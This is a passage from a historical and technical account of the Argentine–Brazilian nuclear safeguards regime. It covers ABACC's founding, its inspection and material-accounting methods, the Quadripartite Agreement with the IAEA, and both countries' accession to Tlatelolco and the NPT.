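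The best witnesses for this test had a stake in the result, which weakens it. Both foreign ministries cite the story of smooth cooperation to resist demands for more intrusive inspection, and Mallea and colleagues say their hardest problem was the participants' wish to tell it that way. Cables from the time plainly show that cooperation was difficult. Six of the seven participants had been diplomats, and the seventh came from Argentina's civilian nuclear commission. Nobody attended from Brazil's nuclear commission or from the Brazilian air force, which had drilled the shafts. Two more Argentines accepted invitations but could not come. Documents on the parallel programme remain scarce. A hidden plan for a weapon therefore remains possible, although the shortage of bomb material makes a serious one before 1990 unlikely.

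Even with those doubts, the second explanation fits the beginning of cooperation better. The first is more useful for the later 1980s, when Alfonsín, who was prosecuting the leaders of the former military government and needed peace abroad, kept pressing a reluctant Brazil for more openness. Mallea and colleagues add a third factor, personal trust, particularly between Alfonsín and Sarney. It probably helped, since Sarney opened Aramar to Alfonsín against the advice of the head of Brazil's nuclear commission. But it deserves only limited weight, because the two men rarely wrote to each other and shared no language, and Argentina had been proposing mutual inspection since before either of them was president.

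Patience also carried little risk for either side, because the plants were small. Brazil could relax about Pilcaniyeu once it had worked out how much electricity the plant received, and Argentina could ignore an empty hole in the ground. Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted to an Argentine plant that could enrich on an industrial scale. They also note that after the defeat of 1982 some Argentine officers discussed using nuclear weapons to secure the Falklands, and that nobody could say what Brazil would have done if the Argentine government had taken up the idea.

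## The mutual inspection system created in 1990 and 1991

During the visits of the late 1980s, each country's engineers saw the other's machines but not its nuclear material accounts. In July 1990 the two governments asked their nuclear officials to design a system for checking those accounts as well.

Marco Marzo, one of the Brazilian officials involved, recalled at the 1996 meeting in Israel that the request had seemed "very mysterious", according to *Afternoon Session*, a transcript from the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group. The officials met five or six times in 1990, alternating between the two countries, and tried to combine two sets of national rules so that a company handling uranium would have the same duties and rights in either country. Nobody had mentioned a new agency or global inspection to them, and they expected Brazil's nuclear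 commission to inspect Argentina's plants and the Argentine commission to inspect Brazil's. Their work produced the Common System of Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials.

### The declaration of 28 November 1990

Both countries had new presidents by then, Carlos Menem in Argentina and Fernando Collor in Brazil. Soon after closing the shaft at Cachimbo, Collor told the UN General Assembly that Brazil was giving up nuclear explosions, even those for peaceful purposes. That ended the dispute within the Brazilian government that had blocked the joint renunciation in 1984.

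Collor and Menem met on 28 November 1990 at Foz do Iguaçu, where Sarney and Alfonsín had met five years earlier, and signed a declaration on a common nuclear policy. The chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was visiting both countries at about that time and obtained a copy. An aide, Burns, sent it to the other commissioners with an English translation (Burns, 1990, *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina*).

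The presidents approved the Common System for all nuclear activities in both countries. They gave the two countries 45 days, until 12 January 1991, to exchange lists of all their nuclear facilities and declare their stocks of nuclear material. In the same period, the countries were to carry out the first mutual inspections, which would cover only each country's central accounts, and show the IAEA how the new records would work. They would then negotiate a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the Common System.

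The last step was to bring the Treaty of Tlatelolco fully into force for both countries. In the English text that Burns circulated, the two countries were to work on this "pending the conclusion" of the agreement with the IAEA, which suggests they would start during those talks. The Spanish original has *una vez concluido*, "once concluded". The presidents therefore put mutual inspection first, the IAEA second and the regional treaty third. They did not mention the NPT.

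Brazil's foreign ministry acknowledged one of the government's motives in a background note to the later treaty, published by FUNAG (1991), a foundation attached to the ministry. The ministry wrote that Brazil wanted to reverse a negative international image in the trade in sensitive technology. More openness was supposed to give poor countries access to the advanced technology they needed while reassuring exporters who feared that it would end up in weapons. This is an official account, but a government has little reason to invent a bad reputation for itself, and the account fits the trouble both countries had had with suppliers since 1974.

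The two countries exchanged their lists and inventories in January 1991. For the rest of the year, officials from each nuclear commission inspected the other country's sites, although no treaty yet required it. Marzo called this a kind of ad hoc regime. Meanwhile, the officials learned that they would also be negotiating with the IAEA. They had to redo much of their work, because they had modelled the Common System on the IAEA's older agreements, which covered particular imports, and now had to match its rules for comprehensive safeguards. Plant operators had to change how they kept records.

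### What the two countries promised at Guadalajara

The governments signed the Bilateral Agreement on 18 July 1991 in Guadalajara, Mexico, where Latin American, Spanish and Portuguese leaders were holding their first joint summit. The agreement has twenty-two articles and an annex with the basic rules of the Common System. Both congresses approved it within five months, and it took effect on 12 December 1991.

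In Article I, each country undertakes to use its nuclear material and facilities only for peaceful purposes. Neither may test, use, make or acquire a nuclear weapon, join others in doing so, or allow one on its territory. The two countries accept identical duties, whereas the NPT places much the same ban on most of its members but exempts five.

The third paragraph of Article I deals with peaceful nuclear explosions, which both countries had claimed the right to conduct since the 1960s. Because no technical distinction is currently possible between peaceful and military nuclear explosives, they renounce every kind of nuclear explosive device for as long as that remains true. Both governments thus accepted the objection that Canada and others had raised in 1968, without admitting that they had been wrong to claim the right. The ban would lapse if somebody found a way to tell the devices apart.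 This could be called a loophole, but a very small one, because it is hard to imagine what the technical distinction would be.

Article II protects each country's right to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and to keep its industrial, technological and commercial secrets. This protection was close to a condition of taking part for Brazil. In a press note on the signing, its foreign ministry described protecting both countries' technological achievements as one of the basic premises of the Common System.

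Article III preserves both countries' right to use nuclear energy to propel or operate any kind of vehicle, including submarines, and classes this as a peaceful application. A nuclear-powered submarine is a warship, so "peaceful" here evidently means "not explosive". Marzo told his audience in Israel that the phrase "does not exclude military activities", and that ABACC inspected all of Brazil's military nuclear work. Inspectors had to enter a navy base to reach the centrifuges, sometimes without notice, which caused considerable practical difficulty with military rank and secrecy.

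Under the annex, ABACC suspends its inspections of nuclear material while a country has it assigned to propulsion, such as for submarine fuel, and the country need not report on it or open the records. ABACC still records the total quantity and composition, and the normal rules apply again when the country takes the material out of that use. The IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members contains a comparable exemption. A nuclear-powered submarine can run for years on one load of fuel, and throughout that time inspectors would know how much uranium was supposed to be on board but could not check that it was there. Brazil's navy had built the country's most successful enrichment programme partly to get such a submarine, and it would probably have resisted an agreement that ruled one out.

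Under Article IV, both countries submit all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities to the Common System. This was the largest practical change, because it extended the system to the plants they had built themselves, including the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar.

### An agency with two equal owners

The remaining articles set up ABACC to run the system. A Commission of four members, two from each country, governs the agency. In the 1990s each government appointed the head of its nuclear commission or regulator and a representative of its foreign ministry. The Commission approves procedures, appoints the professional staff, draws up the list of inspectors and tells a country when something is wrong. Three ABACC staff members, Marzo, Biaggio and Raffo, wrote in *Coopération nucléaire en Amérique du Sud* (1994) that the Commission's rules of procedure require unanimity.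 Either country can therefore block a decision.

A Secretariat in Rio de Janeiro does the daily work. The senior officials from the two countries swap the posts of Secretary and deputy each year. Argentina's official served as Secretary first because Brazil hosts the agency. Each technical area, such as accounting or operations, eventually had one officer from each country.

The agency was small and cheap to run. In 1994 Marzo and colleagues reported that its usual staff consisted of the two Secretaries, six technical officers, two administrators and four assistants, and that its annual budget was about $2 million. The budget excluded equipment and the pay of inspectors and consultants, who were paid by their own countries. The two governments share ABACC's costs equally.

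Equal control suited Argentina and Brazil partly because they had similar amounts to inspect. In the mid-1990s ABACC covered 37 sites in Argentina and 30 in Brazil, from power stations to small laboratories. Argentina had one enrichment plant and Brazil had two, so each government gained about as much access as it gave. The same rules would have placed very different burdens on them if one country had forty sites and the other had two.

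### Inspectors who cross the border

Article XIII requires Argentine inspectors to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to inspect Argentine ones. ABACC says this is meant to keep the results impartial. Inspectors never have to judge a plant run by their colleagues or owned by the government that pays them.

Most inspectors normally work for the national nuclear authorities or other official bodies, and work for ABACC only when the Secretariat calls them up for a mission. Governments propose the candidates, the Commission accepts or rejects them, and the Secretariat picks a team from the approved list. There were about sixty inspectors in 1994 and seventy a couple of years later. In 1995 they worked a total of 1,489 days for the agency, or about three weeks each.

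While on a mission, inspectors answer only to the Secretariat and may not take instructions from anyone else, including their own government. Afterwards they go back to their normal jobs. *Agencia Brasileño-Argentina de Contabilidad y Control de Materiales Nucleares* (Oliveira and Marcuzzo Do Canto, 2009), a presentation by ABACC's two Secretaries, shows the same arrangement still in place eighteen years later, when ABACC paid the inspectors' expenses but no permanent salary.

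ABACC normally sends inspectors in pairs. One is a safeguards specialist who concentrates on the records and measurements. The other knows how to design or run that type of plant and is more likely to notice a pipe that does not appear on the drawings. Marzo and colleagues add that plant specialists who see another country's operators struggle with their records can improve the records at home. They also get to know the people who work in the other country's most sensitive laboratories. It is harder to move a team of centrifuge engineers to a secret project if the neighbours know their names and where they normally work.

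The main strength of the arrangement is that inspectors come from the country with the most to lose if the other cheats. Argentina would have been the first to worry about a Brazilian bomb, and its engineers had run a secret enrichment programme themselves, so they had some idea how Brazil might hide one.

But the same arrangement creates a risk of collusion. Inspectors can't protect their own country's plants because they inspect only the other country's, but the two countries could still strike a bargain. Both governments might want to conceal something from outsiders or, more plausibly, one might find an embarrassing shortfall in the other's accounts and prefer to settle it quietly. The inspectors depend on their governments for nomination, pay and later careers, and they know that inspectors from the other side will soon visit their own plants. When Argentina learned about the Cachimbo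 shafts in 1986, it let the matter drop because relations were good. There is no known case of ABACC inspectors doing the same, but Argentina could again choose not to pursue a discovery.

Some of the working rules make it harder for an individual to be lenient or for a plant to be dishonest. Inspectors send samples taken in Argentina to a laboratory in Brazil, and Brazilian samples to Argentina, so neither country can alter the analysis of its own material. Different people may inspect a site each time, so each team has to write a report detailed enough for the next team to follow up any dispute. Officials of both nationalities then evaluate the report. These rules would not stop two governments that had decided to cheat together, which is the best argument for having the IAEA reach its own conclusions as well.

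### From the plant's drawings to the inspection report

Material accounting at a nuclear plant is like stocktaking in a warehouse, except that some of the stock is powder, gas or residue stuck in the pipes. A factory that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium is a good example because it handles large amounts of loose material.

The operator first fills in a technical questionnaire describing the plant's layout, its equipment, the route the uranium takes and the instruments that measure it. The national authority passes the questionnaire to ABACC. Inspectors then walk through the building to compare it with the description. They check again on later visits, since an operator could add a pipe or a room after the first inspection. ABACC and the national authority also agree on an application manual for the plant, which sets out what the operator, the authority and ABACC must each do.

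The next step is to divide the plant into material balance areas. Each is a part of the site, or sometimes the whole site, where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and periodically count what is inside. A fuel factory might have one area for the store where uranium arrives and another for the workshops. The Common System does not cover uranium ore. It applies once the material is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, and stops applying when the material has been used up or diluted beyond recovery.

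Within each area the operator records every receipt, shipment and loss. The country uses these records to send ABACC three kinds of report, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. An inventory change report covers movements over a period such as a month. A physical inventory listing shows what the operator found at a stocktake, usually held once a year. A material balance report combines the two and shows any difference.

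ABACC decides how often to inspect by criteria in the Common System. These include the type and quantity of material, how long it would take to convert into a weapon, the kind of plant, and whether seals and cameras can do part of the inspectors' work. Marzo preferred these criteria to the IAEA's broader guidelines, which he thought let the IAEA choose the number of inspections arbitrarily. His view is not neutral, because he was comparing his own agency with a larger one that it had to negotiate with. Still, fixed criteria probably appealed to governments that had long complained about rules others could tighten at will. In the mid-1990s Argentina's fuel factory normally received one full stocktake inspection and three shorter inspections a year, totaling 21 inspector-days.

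Before each mission, the inspectors go to ABACC for a briefing and to collect their instruments and seals. At the plant, the operator accompanies them throughout. The inspectors first check that the operator's records agree with the reports the country has sent. *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures* (1997) describes how the agency designed this audit for inspectors who had other jobs most of the year. The procedure had to work for both paper and computer records.

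The inspectors then check the material itself. They count drums and fuel rods, read the labels and weigh a selection. They can estimate how enriched the uranium is without opening the container, because uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a particular energy. A detector connected to a multi-channel analyser, which sorts the rays by energy, measures how strong those rays are. For greater accuracy, they take small samples for chemical analysis in the other country.

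Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeating all this on every visit. If inspectors measure a drum, put a numbered seal on it, and find the seal intact six months later, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Cameras cover doors and storage areas for the same reason. These devices can show that nobody has moved or opened something, but not how much is in it, so they are useful only after a good measurement.

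The inspectors make their own assessment at the plant, because Marzo wanted them to think about what they were seeing and not be "robot inspectors" filling in forms. Staff at headquarters then do a second evaluation, checking whether the stocks and balances add up and whether the amount one plant shipped matches the amount the next received. ABACC notifies the national authority of the result.

### Working out a balance

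Suppose the fuel factory starts the year with 10,000 kg of uranium, receives 4,000 kg and ships 3,900 kg. Its books should then show 10,100 kg. At the stocktake, the operator and inspectors find 10,060 kg. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

10,000 + 4,000 − 3,900 − 10,060 = 40 kg

Forty kilograms can go missing without theft. Some powder sticks to filters and pipes, some ends up in waste drums that are hard to measure, and every scale is slightly inaccurate. The inspectors therefore need to know how large a difference ordinary measurement error could produce.

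Each of the four figures in the sum has its own error. Assume that the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error, is 17 kg for each stocktake and 5 kg for each of the yearly totals of receipts and shipments. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

√(17² + 17² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 25 kg

The 40 kg difference is 1.6 times this figure. If nothing were missing and measurement errors followed a bell curve, an apparent loss at least that large would occur in about one balance in eighteen. An agency that accepted false alarms in 5 per cent of balances would set its threshold at about 41 kg, so this result would fall just below it. The inspectors would have reason to look at the filters and check the scales, but they could not call the difference evidence of theft.

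They also need to know whether the missing amount would matter if someone had taken it. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses along the way. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment, 40 kg of uranium contains only 1.6 kg of uranium-235, about 2 per cent of a significant quantity. To obtain 75 kg of uranium-235 from this factory, someone would have to remove 1,875 kg of uranium, which is 75 times the standard deviation and too much to mistake for a measurement error.

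A thief might take 40 kg every year, hoping that each loss would pass as error. After four years the total would be 160 kg. But each closing stocktake is also the next year's opening one, so its error cancels out when inspectors add the balances together. Only the errors in the first and last stocktakes and in the eight yearly totals of receipts and shipments remain, with a combined standard deviation of about 28 kg. The loss would be more than five times that, so inspectors who added up the balances would notice it. Before concluding that material had been stolen, they would have to rule out a scale that always read low when weighing shipments, because that error also builds up from year to year. At 40 kg a year, the thief would need almost 47 years to collect a significant quantity.

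The seriousness of losing 40 kg of uranium depends on its enrichment. The loss would hardly matter in a fuel factory. But if the missing uranium were 90 per cent uranium-235, it would contain 36 kg of that isotope, more than the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so the same loss from a store of weapon-grade material would be an emergency.

Accounting also cannot detect uranium that a country leaves out of its initial declaration, however accurate the scales, because the calculation begins with the declared stock. If the factory had started with 10,500 kg and the operator had hidden 500 kg in another building before the first inspection, the books would still show a difference of 40 kg. To find the hidden uranium, inspectors would have to compare the declaration with the plant's past production or visit places the country had not listed. ABACC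 can make special inspections, with access to additional places or information, when the access or information it already has is inadequate. But in its first years it mostly had to establish what the declared plants contained.

### When the accounts do not add up

If the evaluation turns up a discrepancy that the operator cannot explain, the Secretariat must inform the Commission immediately. The Commission raises it with the country concerned, which must correct the problem. This would usually mean finding a wrong entry, measuring something again or recalibrating an instrument.

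The Commission must also tell both governments if one of them has broken the agreement. Under the unanimity rule, however, the accused country's two members could block a finding that there had been a breach. Oliveira and Marcuzzo Do Canto write that ABACC has the power to report but no mandate to impose sanctions.

The accused country cannot, however, stop its neighbour from responding. Under Article XIX, if one country seriously breaches the agreement, the other may end it or suspend all or part of it, and notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The article does not require the Commission to decide anything first. Argentina's two commissioners would have seen the same inspection results as Brazil's, and Argentina's government could act on them.

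Ending the agreement would be a drastic remedy, since the injured country would lose its own access just when it most wanted to know what the other was doing. The practical threat was probably that the other country would then be free to resume its own work on explosives, and that foreign suppliers would have an excellent reason to stop selling. The agreement provides no court or arbitrator for lesser disputes, so the two foreign ministries have to settle them. Either country can also leave without giving a reason, on six months' notice.

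ABACC may not reveal confidential information about either country's nuclear programme without that country's express consent, and its staff and inspectors remain bound by the same duty after they leave. If an Argentine inspector passed on the design of a Brazilian centrifuge, Argentina would have to prosecute under its own law, wherever the offence took place. Each country therefore depends on the other's courts to protect its secrets. This respects both countries' sovereignty, but it is a weak deterrent if the inspector's own government has asked for the information. At enrichment plants, the two sides relied more on limiting what inspectors could see.

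### The first inspections

ABACC spent the first half of 1992 finding offices, staff and money. Brazil signed the agreement on ABACC's headquarters in March, and the Secretariat began work in Rio in July. ABACC lists its first two Secretaries as Jorge Coll and Carlos Feu. Both countries submitted their declarations of initial stocks in September, replacing the lists they had exchanged in January 1991. The agency trained inspectors at two seminars that year, one in each country.

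ABACC carried out eleven inspections in 1992. Inspectors checked the design of a plant in six of them and verified nuclear material in the other five. According to figures Marzo presented at the ISIS session, the inspectors spent 28 person-days on site, so an average visit took two people a little more than a day. Preparation, reports and other work away from the plants took another 86 person-days. Many of the sites were small research laboratories that changed their experiments often and had not been designed for inspection. A first visit to one of these could take a lot of work even if the laboratory held only a few kilograms of uranium.

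The Secretariat gave priority to material that the IAEA was not already inspecting under the old supply contracts, including whatever the two countries had produced in their secret programmes. This was sensible because a mistake there would have mattered most. Marzo's table shows 35 more inspections in 1993, for a total of 46. Marzo and colleagues had earlier reported 56 inspections up to December 1993, and it is unclear which count is right. They also reported that by then ABACC had verified the design and initial stocks of every plant outside the IAEA's existing safeguards.

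## How the two countries joined global safeguards, 1991–1998

By the end of 1993, ABACC had checked every plant not covered by the IAEA's older agreements, but only Argentina and Brazil received the results. Everyone else had to trust two governments that had each hidden enrichment work in the 1980s.

### Why other governments wanted more

The Argentine ambassador Julio Carasales (1995) explained in *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* that two countries can reassure each other through a joint agency, but outsiders cannot tell whether its inspections are reliable. The inspections may be superficial, or the two countries may be using them to cover a plan against a third. Foreign experts had such doubts before ABACC existed. At a seminar in Montevideo in October 1989, most participants from outside Latin America thought the nuclear cooperation was meant to distract attention from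 programmes that were not really peaceful.

Suppliers had the more practical objection that inspection by a neighbour did not satisfy their export rules. American law already made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. The United States also blocked sales of fast computers to Brazil's state oil company, space research institute and universities because it suspected a secret weapons programme.

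Carasales doubts that export controls were a major reason for the change, since both countries had coped by finding other suppliers or making the parts themselves. But he concedes that this became harder as nuclear budgets shrank and suppliers tightened their rules. He probably gives trade too little weight, because Brazil's foreign ministry had named the country's bad reputation in the technology trade as a motive.

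The two presidents had planned in November 1990 to bring in the IAEA, and officials began talks with the agency while they were still drafting the Bilateral Agreement. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement in Vienna on 13 December 1991, five months after the two countries signed the Bilateral Agreement in Guadalajara and one day after it took effect. Jorge Coll signed for ABACC, which would not have a working office for another seven months. According to Carasales, the negotiators had an unspoken understanding that the duties would be almost identical to those of NPT members, although both governments still opposed the NPT.

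### What the four parties agreed

The agreement has 98 articles and a protocol with 19 more, all printed in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991). Much of it follows the IAEA's standard agreement with NPT members, but the preamble does not mention the NPT. It says the two countries "voluntarily requested" safeguards and wanted the Common System as the basis.

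Under Article 1, both countries accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities, solely to verify that none goes into weapons or other nuclear explosives. They had refused this commitment since the 1960s. The IAEA now keeps one inventory for each country, wherever the material came from. Article 23 suspends the IAEA's older agreements with the two countries, but the IAEA must first consult any foreign supplier that was a party to them.

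Under Article 2, the IAEA has both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied. It does this by verifying the findings of the Common System. The IAEA must make its own measurements and observations, but it must also take "due account" of how well the system works. Under Article 3, both agencies must avoid unnecessary duplication. These requirements can conflict. An IAEA inspector who reweighs a drum that ABACC weighed last month is duplicating work, but without some reweighing the IAEA would just be endorsing ABACC's figures.

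The agreement deals with this partly by capping the IAEA's routine inspections. The cap depends on effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to uranium the closer it is to weapon grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A fuel factory holding 10,000 kg of uranium at 4 per cent would have:

10,000 × 0.04² = 16 effective kilograms

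The maximum for such a factory is 100 inspector-days a year, plus 0.4 of a day for each effective kilogram:

100 + 0.4 × 16 ≈ 106 inspector-days

ABACC normally spent 21 inspector-days a year at Argentina's fuel factory, so a cap of this size would rarely restrict inspections. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, the cap is at least 450 inspector-days. The IAEA may make only one routine inspection a year at a small site, such as a laboratory, with no more than 5 effective kilograms of nuclear material, equivalent to about 6 kg of weapon-grade uranium or 50 tonnes of natural uranium.

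Below the cap, how much the IAEA inspects depends on how well ABACC performs. Article 79 lists the criteria, including how promptly ABACC reports, whether its figures match the IAEA's, how much material is unaccounted for, and how independent ABACC is of the companies that run the plants. A good record should therefore bring fewer IAEA visits, which gives both countries a reason to want ABACC to be strict.

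Under Article 8, the IAEA must ask the two countries, through ABACC, to consent to each inspector it proposes. They have thirty days to reply and can object at any time, even after accepting an inspector. If they refuse so many that inspections suffer, the IAEA's Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors, the member governments that oversee the agency. The agreement also lets a country show especially sensitive designs on its own premises instead of sending them to Vienna, and it has special procedures for submarine fuel.

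### Dividing the work

The Protocol begins with the principle that ABACC and the IAEA must each reach their own conclusions, but they share much of the work that leads to them.

ABACC keeps central accounts from both countries' reports and passes the figures on to the IAEA, including monthly reports of changes in stock. Each agency examines the design of every plant separately. For each plant, the two agencies and the country agree on an estimate of how many days each agency will normally spend on inspections. These estimates hold only while ABACC keeps sending its reports and doing its share of the inspections.

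At the plant, inspectors from both agencies work together where they can. They take samples at the same time from the same randomly chosen items, so the operator only has to open each drum once. The IAEA normally gives 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at the most sensitive plants and a week's notice elsewhere, but it can make some visits without warning. ABACC and the country may send people along, provided they do not delay the IAEA inspectors.

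ABACC must give the IAEA its reports on all inspections under the agreement, while the IAEA only has to tell ABACC its own results and conclusions. The two agencies are hardly equal partners, which makes sense if the IAEA's job is to check ABACC.

### When the agencies disagree

In a hypothetical case, a fuel factory's accounts show a loss of 40 kg. The operator blames a clogged filter and ABACC accepts the explanation, but the IAEA's inspectors do not.

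The IAEA can first ask ABACC to clarify its reports, and it can request extra measurements and samples at its own expense. If questions remain, they go to a technical sub-committee and then to the Liaison Committee, which includes representatives of both countries and both agencies. The committee can propose changes, such as more inspection days at the factory, but it cannot tell either agency what to conclude. The Protocol requires the committee to meet at least once a year, but NTI lists its ninth meeting in June 2003 and its tenth in December 2008, so it evidently did not meet every year.

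The IAEA can also make a special inspection if its information is inadequate. It must first consult ABACC and the country, and it needs their agreement to visit places that routine inspections don't cover. If they refuse, either side can go to arbitration. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC jointly name two arbitrators, the IAEA names two, and those four choose a chair. A decision needs the support of at least three of the five and binds all parties. This procedure groups ABACC with the countries it inspects, which would be awkward if ABACC agreed with the IAEA.

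Arbitration could take months, and uranium can be diverted much faster, so Article 14 lets the Board demand urgent action from ABACC or the country without waiting for the arbitrators.

The Board's greatest power, under Article 15, is to report to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. It can do this without proving that anyone diverted uranium, but it must first consider how much assurance the inspections have already given and give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The country cannot take the Board's finding to arbitration.

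The IAEA's Board makes up for the unanimity rule in ABACC's own Commission, because no country has a veto on the Board. A discrepancy that both countries preferred to overlook could still reach the Security Council if IAEA inspectors noticed it.

The later stages of this procedure seem never to have been needed. Brazil's government wrote in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a report to the other NPT members, that the two agencies' annual reports had never raised any doubt about either country's compliance. Governments tend to describe their own records favourably, but the other members would have known if the Board had made a finding under Article 15.

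### The long wait for ratification

The agreement with the IAEA took more than two years to come into force, and Brazil did not join the NPT until 1998.

| Step | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral Agreement takes effect | 12 December 1991 | 12 December 1991 |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco takes effect | 18 January 1994 | 30 May 1994 |
| Quadripartite Agreement takes effect | 4 March 1994 | 4 March 1994 |
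| Accession to the NPT | 10 February 1995 | 18 September 1998 |

Brazil caused most of the delay over the Quadripartite Agreement. Carasales reports that an active lobby there opposed both the agreement and the Treaty of Tlatelolco, making arguments similar to those of Argentine critics but much more forcefully. Brazil's decree approving the Quadripartite Agreement is dated 24 February 1994, eight days before the agreement took effect. Until the agreement took effect, ABACC was the only outside inspector at the plants the two countries had built for themselves, including Pilcaniyeu and Aramar, and mutual inspection has not operated alone there since.

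Argentina and Brazil wanted changes to the Treaty of Tlatelolco before they would accept it. Together with Chile, they objected to its inspection rules, which allowed the treaty's own agency, OPANAL, to make special inspections at a member's request. The three countries thought this threatened their commercial and technical secrets. OPANAL had never made such an inspection, and they thought it lacked both the staff and the equipment to do so. They proposed leaving special inspections to the IAEA. Mexico consulted the other members, and a conference in Mexico City unanimously approved the amendments on 26 August 1992.

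The amendments left the treaty's main obligations unchanged. Article 18, on peaceful nuclear explosions, stayed as it was, although Argentina and Brazil had already given up such explosions in a separate treaty with each other. In 1994 Argentina, Brazil and Chile waived the conditions that had kept the treaty from binding them. Until then, about half the region's land and people, mostly in these three countries, had been outside the treaty. Now Argentina and Brazil had promised the rest of Latin America that they would not acquire nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers' promise not to use such weapons against members covered them too.

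### Argentina joins the NPT

By this time Argentina and Brazil had accepted more duties than the NPT would have imposed. Argentina therefore saw no reason to stay out of the treaty, since it already met the main obligations, while Brazil thought joining was unnecessary because it would add nothing.

Carasales attributes Argentina's decision to join the NPT largely to President Menem's foreign policy. Argentina's relations with Washington had been cool for a century, but Menem aligned the country closely with the United States and sent a ship to the Gulf War. The spread of nuclear weapons was one of Washington's main concerns, so staying outside the NPT would have undercut this policy. It would also have left Argentina among the few holdouts and raised doubts about its good faith. Some officials hoped that membership would bring more foreign nuclear technology.

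Menem sent the treaty to Congress in July 1994. Observers expected a fierce debate after twenty-five years of speeches against it, but Congress finished approving it on 23 December with only token resistance from Alfonsín's Radical Party. Argentina deposited its accession in Washington on 10 February 1995 and a few months later backed making the treaty permanent.

The public was less united than Congress. In May 1996 the Centro de Estudios para la Nueva Mayoría, a polling organisation, asked more than 1,000 people in and around Buenos Aires about nuclear weapons. Forty per cent agreed with giving up the option to build them, 38 per cent would have kept it open, and 9 per cent thought Argentina should have built them. One poll of the capital cannot show what the whole country thought, but nationalist feeling about nuclear policy had clearly survived. It no longer had defenders in government,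 because defeat and misrule had discredited the armed forces, while the atomic energy commission was losing funding and influence.

### Brazil joins the NPT

Brazil stayed out of the NPT for another three and a half years. In 1997 the Arms Control Association, an American organisation, noted that Brazil still resisted the treaty as discriminatory, the same objection its diplomats had made in 1968.

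On 20 June 1997 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso asked Congress to approve Brazil's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Brazil and Cuba were then the only countries in the Americas outside the treaty. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Brazil Near to Signing NPT* (1997), Cardoso called it a "legally perfect guarantee" that Brazil would not develop a nuclear weapon. He also said that disarmament and non-proliferation were converging after the Cold War, and added, "It was time we decided to influence the process from within."

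In its 2015 report, Brazil gave similar reasons. Tensions had eased since the Cold War, and the 1995 NPT conference had adopted a stronger process for reviewing how members kept their promises. Brazil still objected to the treaty's "built-in asymmetry", which it said only the complete elimination of nuclear arsenals could correct, and it wanted to join the other members in working toward that goal.

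The 1995 conference had also made staying out of the treaty less useful. The treaty originally had a twenty-five-year term, and its members made it permanent. A country that objected to the treaty from outside could no longer hope that it would expire or that members would have to bargain over its renewal.

Brazil's Congress approved accession to the NPT by Legislative Decree 65 of 2 July 1998, on the understanding that states would take effective measures to end the nuclear arms race at an early date and eliminate nuclear weapons completely. The part about the arms race repeats Article VI of the treaty. The part about elimination is firmer than the article, which only obliges members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The understanding was more a political statement than a condition, because it set no deadline and did not say what Brazil would do if the nuclear powers kept their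 weapons. Still, it put the objection into a Brazilian legal act that later governments could cite.

Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Brazil's Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, congratulated Brazil on 13 July for joining the NPT and ratifying the treaty against nuclear tests, before it had formally done either. India and Pakistan had tested weapons in May, and Clinton praised Brazil for choosing "to invest in its people, not in a costly arms race". The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Moves to Join CTBT, NPT* (1998) described the formal accession as some weeks away. Brazil ratified the test ban on 24 July and joined the NPT on 18 September. Brazil's president then brought the NPT into domestic law with the Presidência da República's *Decreto No 2.864, de 7 de dezembro de 1998* (1998).

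### An alternative to the treaty or a route into it

On one reading, Argentina and Brazil built ABACC as an alternative to the NPT. The last step in the presidents' 1990 plan was the Treaty of Tlatelolco, and neither government announced that it aimed to join the NPT later. Argentina's eventual decision to join surprised even close observers. Brazil said for years that its existing agreements were enough.

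Under Article 26, the Quadripartite Agreement lasts as long as the two countries remain parties to the Bilateral Agreement, which either can leave on six months' notice. The IAEA's right to inspect everything therefore depended at first on both countries staying in that treaty. Tlatelolco and the NPT later made this right more secure, because both require safeguards whatever happens to ABACC.

Suppliers accepted the alternative. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose rules both countries had once complained about, admitted Argentina in 1994 and Brazil in 1996, in each case before the country had joined the NPT. As members, both helped write the group's rules.

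The other reading is that ABACC was a route into the global system. Redick (2017) treats mutual inspection and comprehensive IAEA safeguards as parts of a single policy that began in 1990. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, judged in 1995 that the two countries had given up the illusion of an independent nuclear policy. Later documents support this reading. Each new NPT member needs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and Argentina and Brazil already had one, so inspectors needed no new rights. The IAEA's *Agreement of 13 December 1991 Between the Republic of Argentina* (1991) lists the exchanges of letters that connected that agreement to the two treaties, in 1997 for Argentina and in 1998 and 2000 for Brazil.

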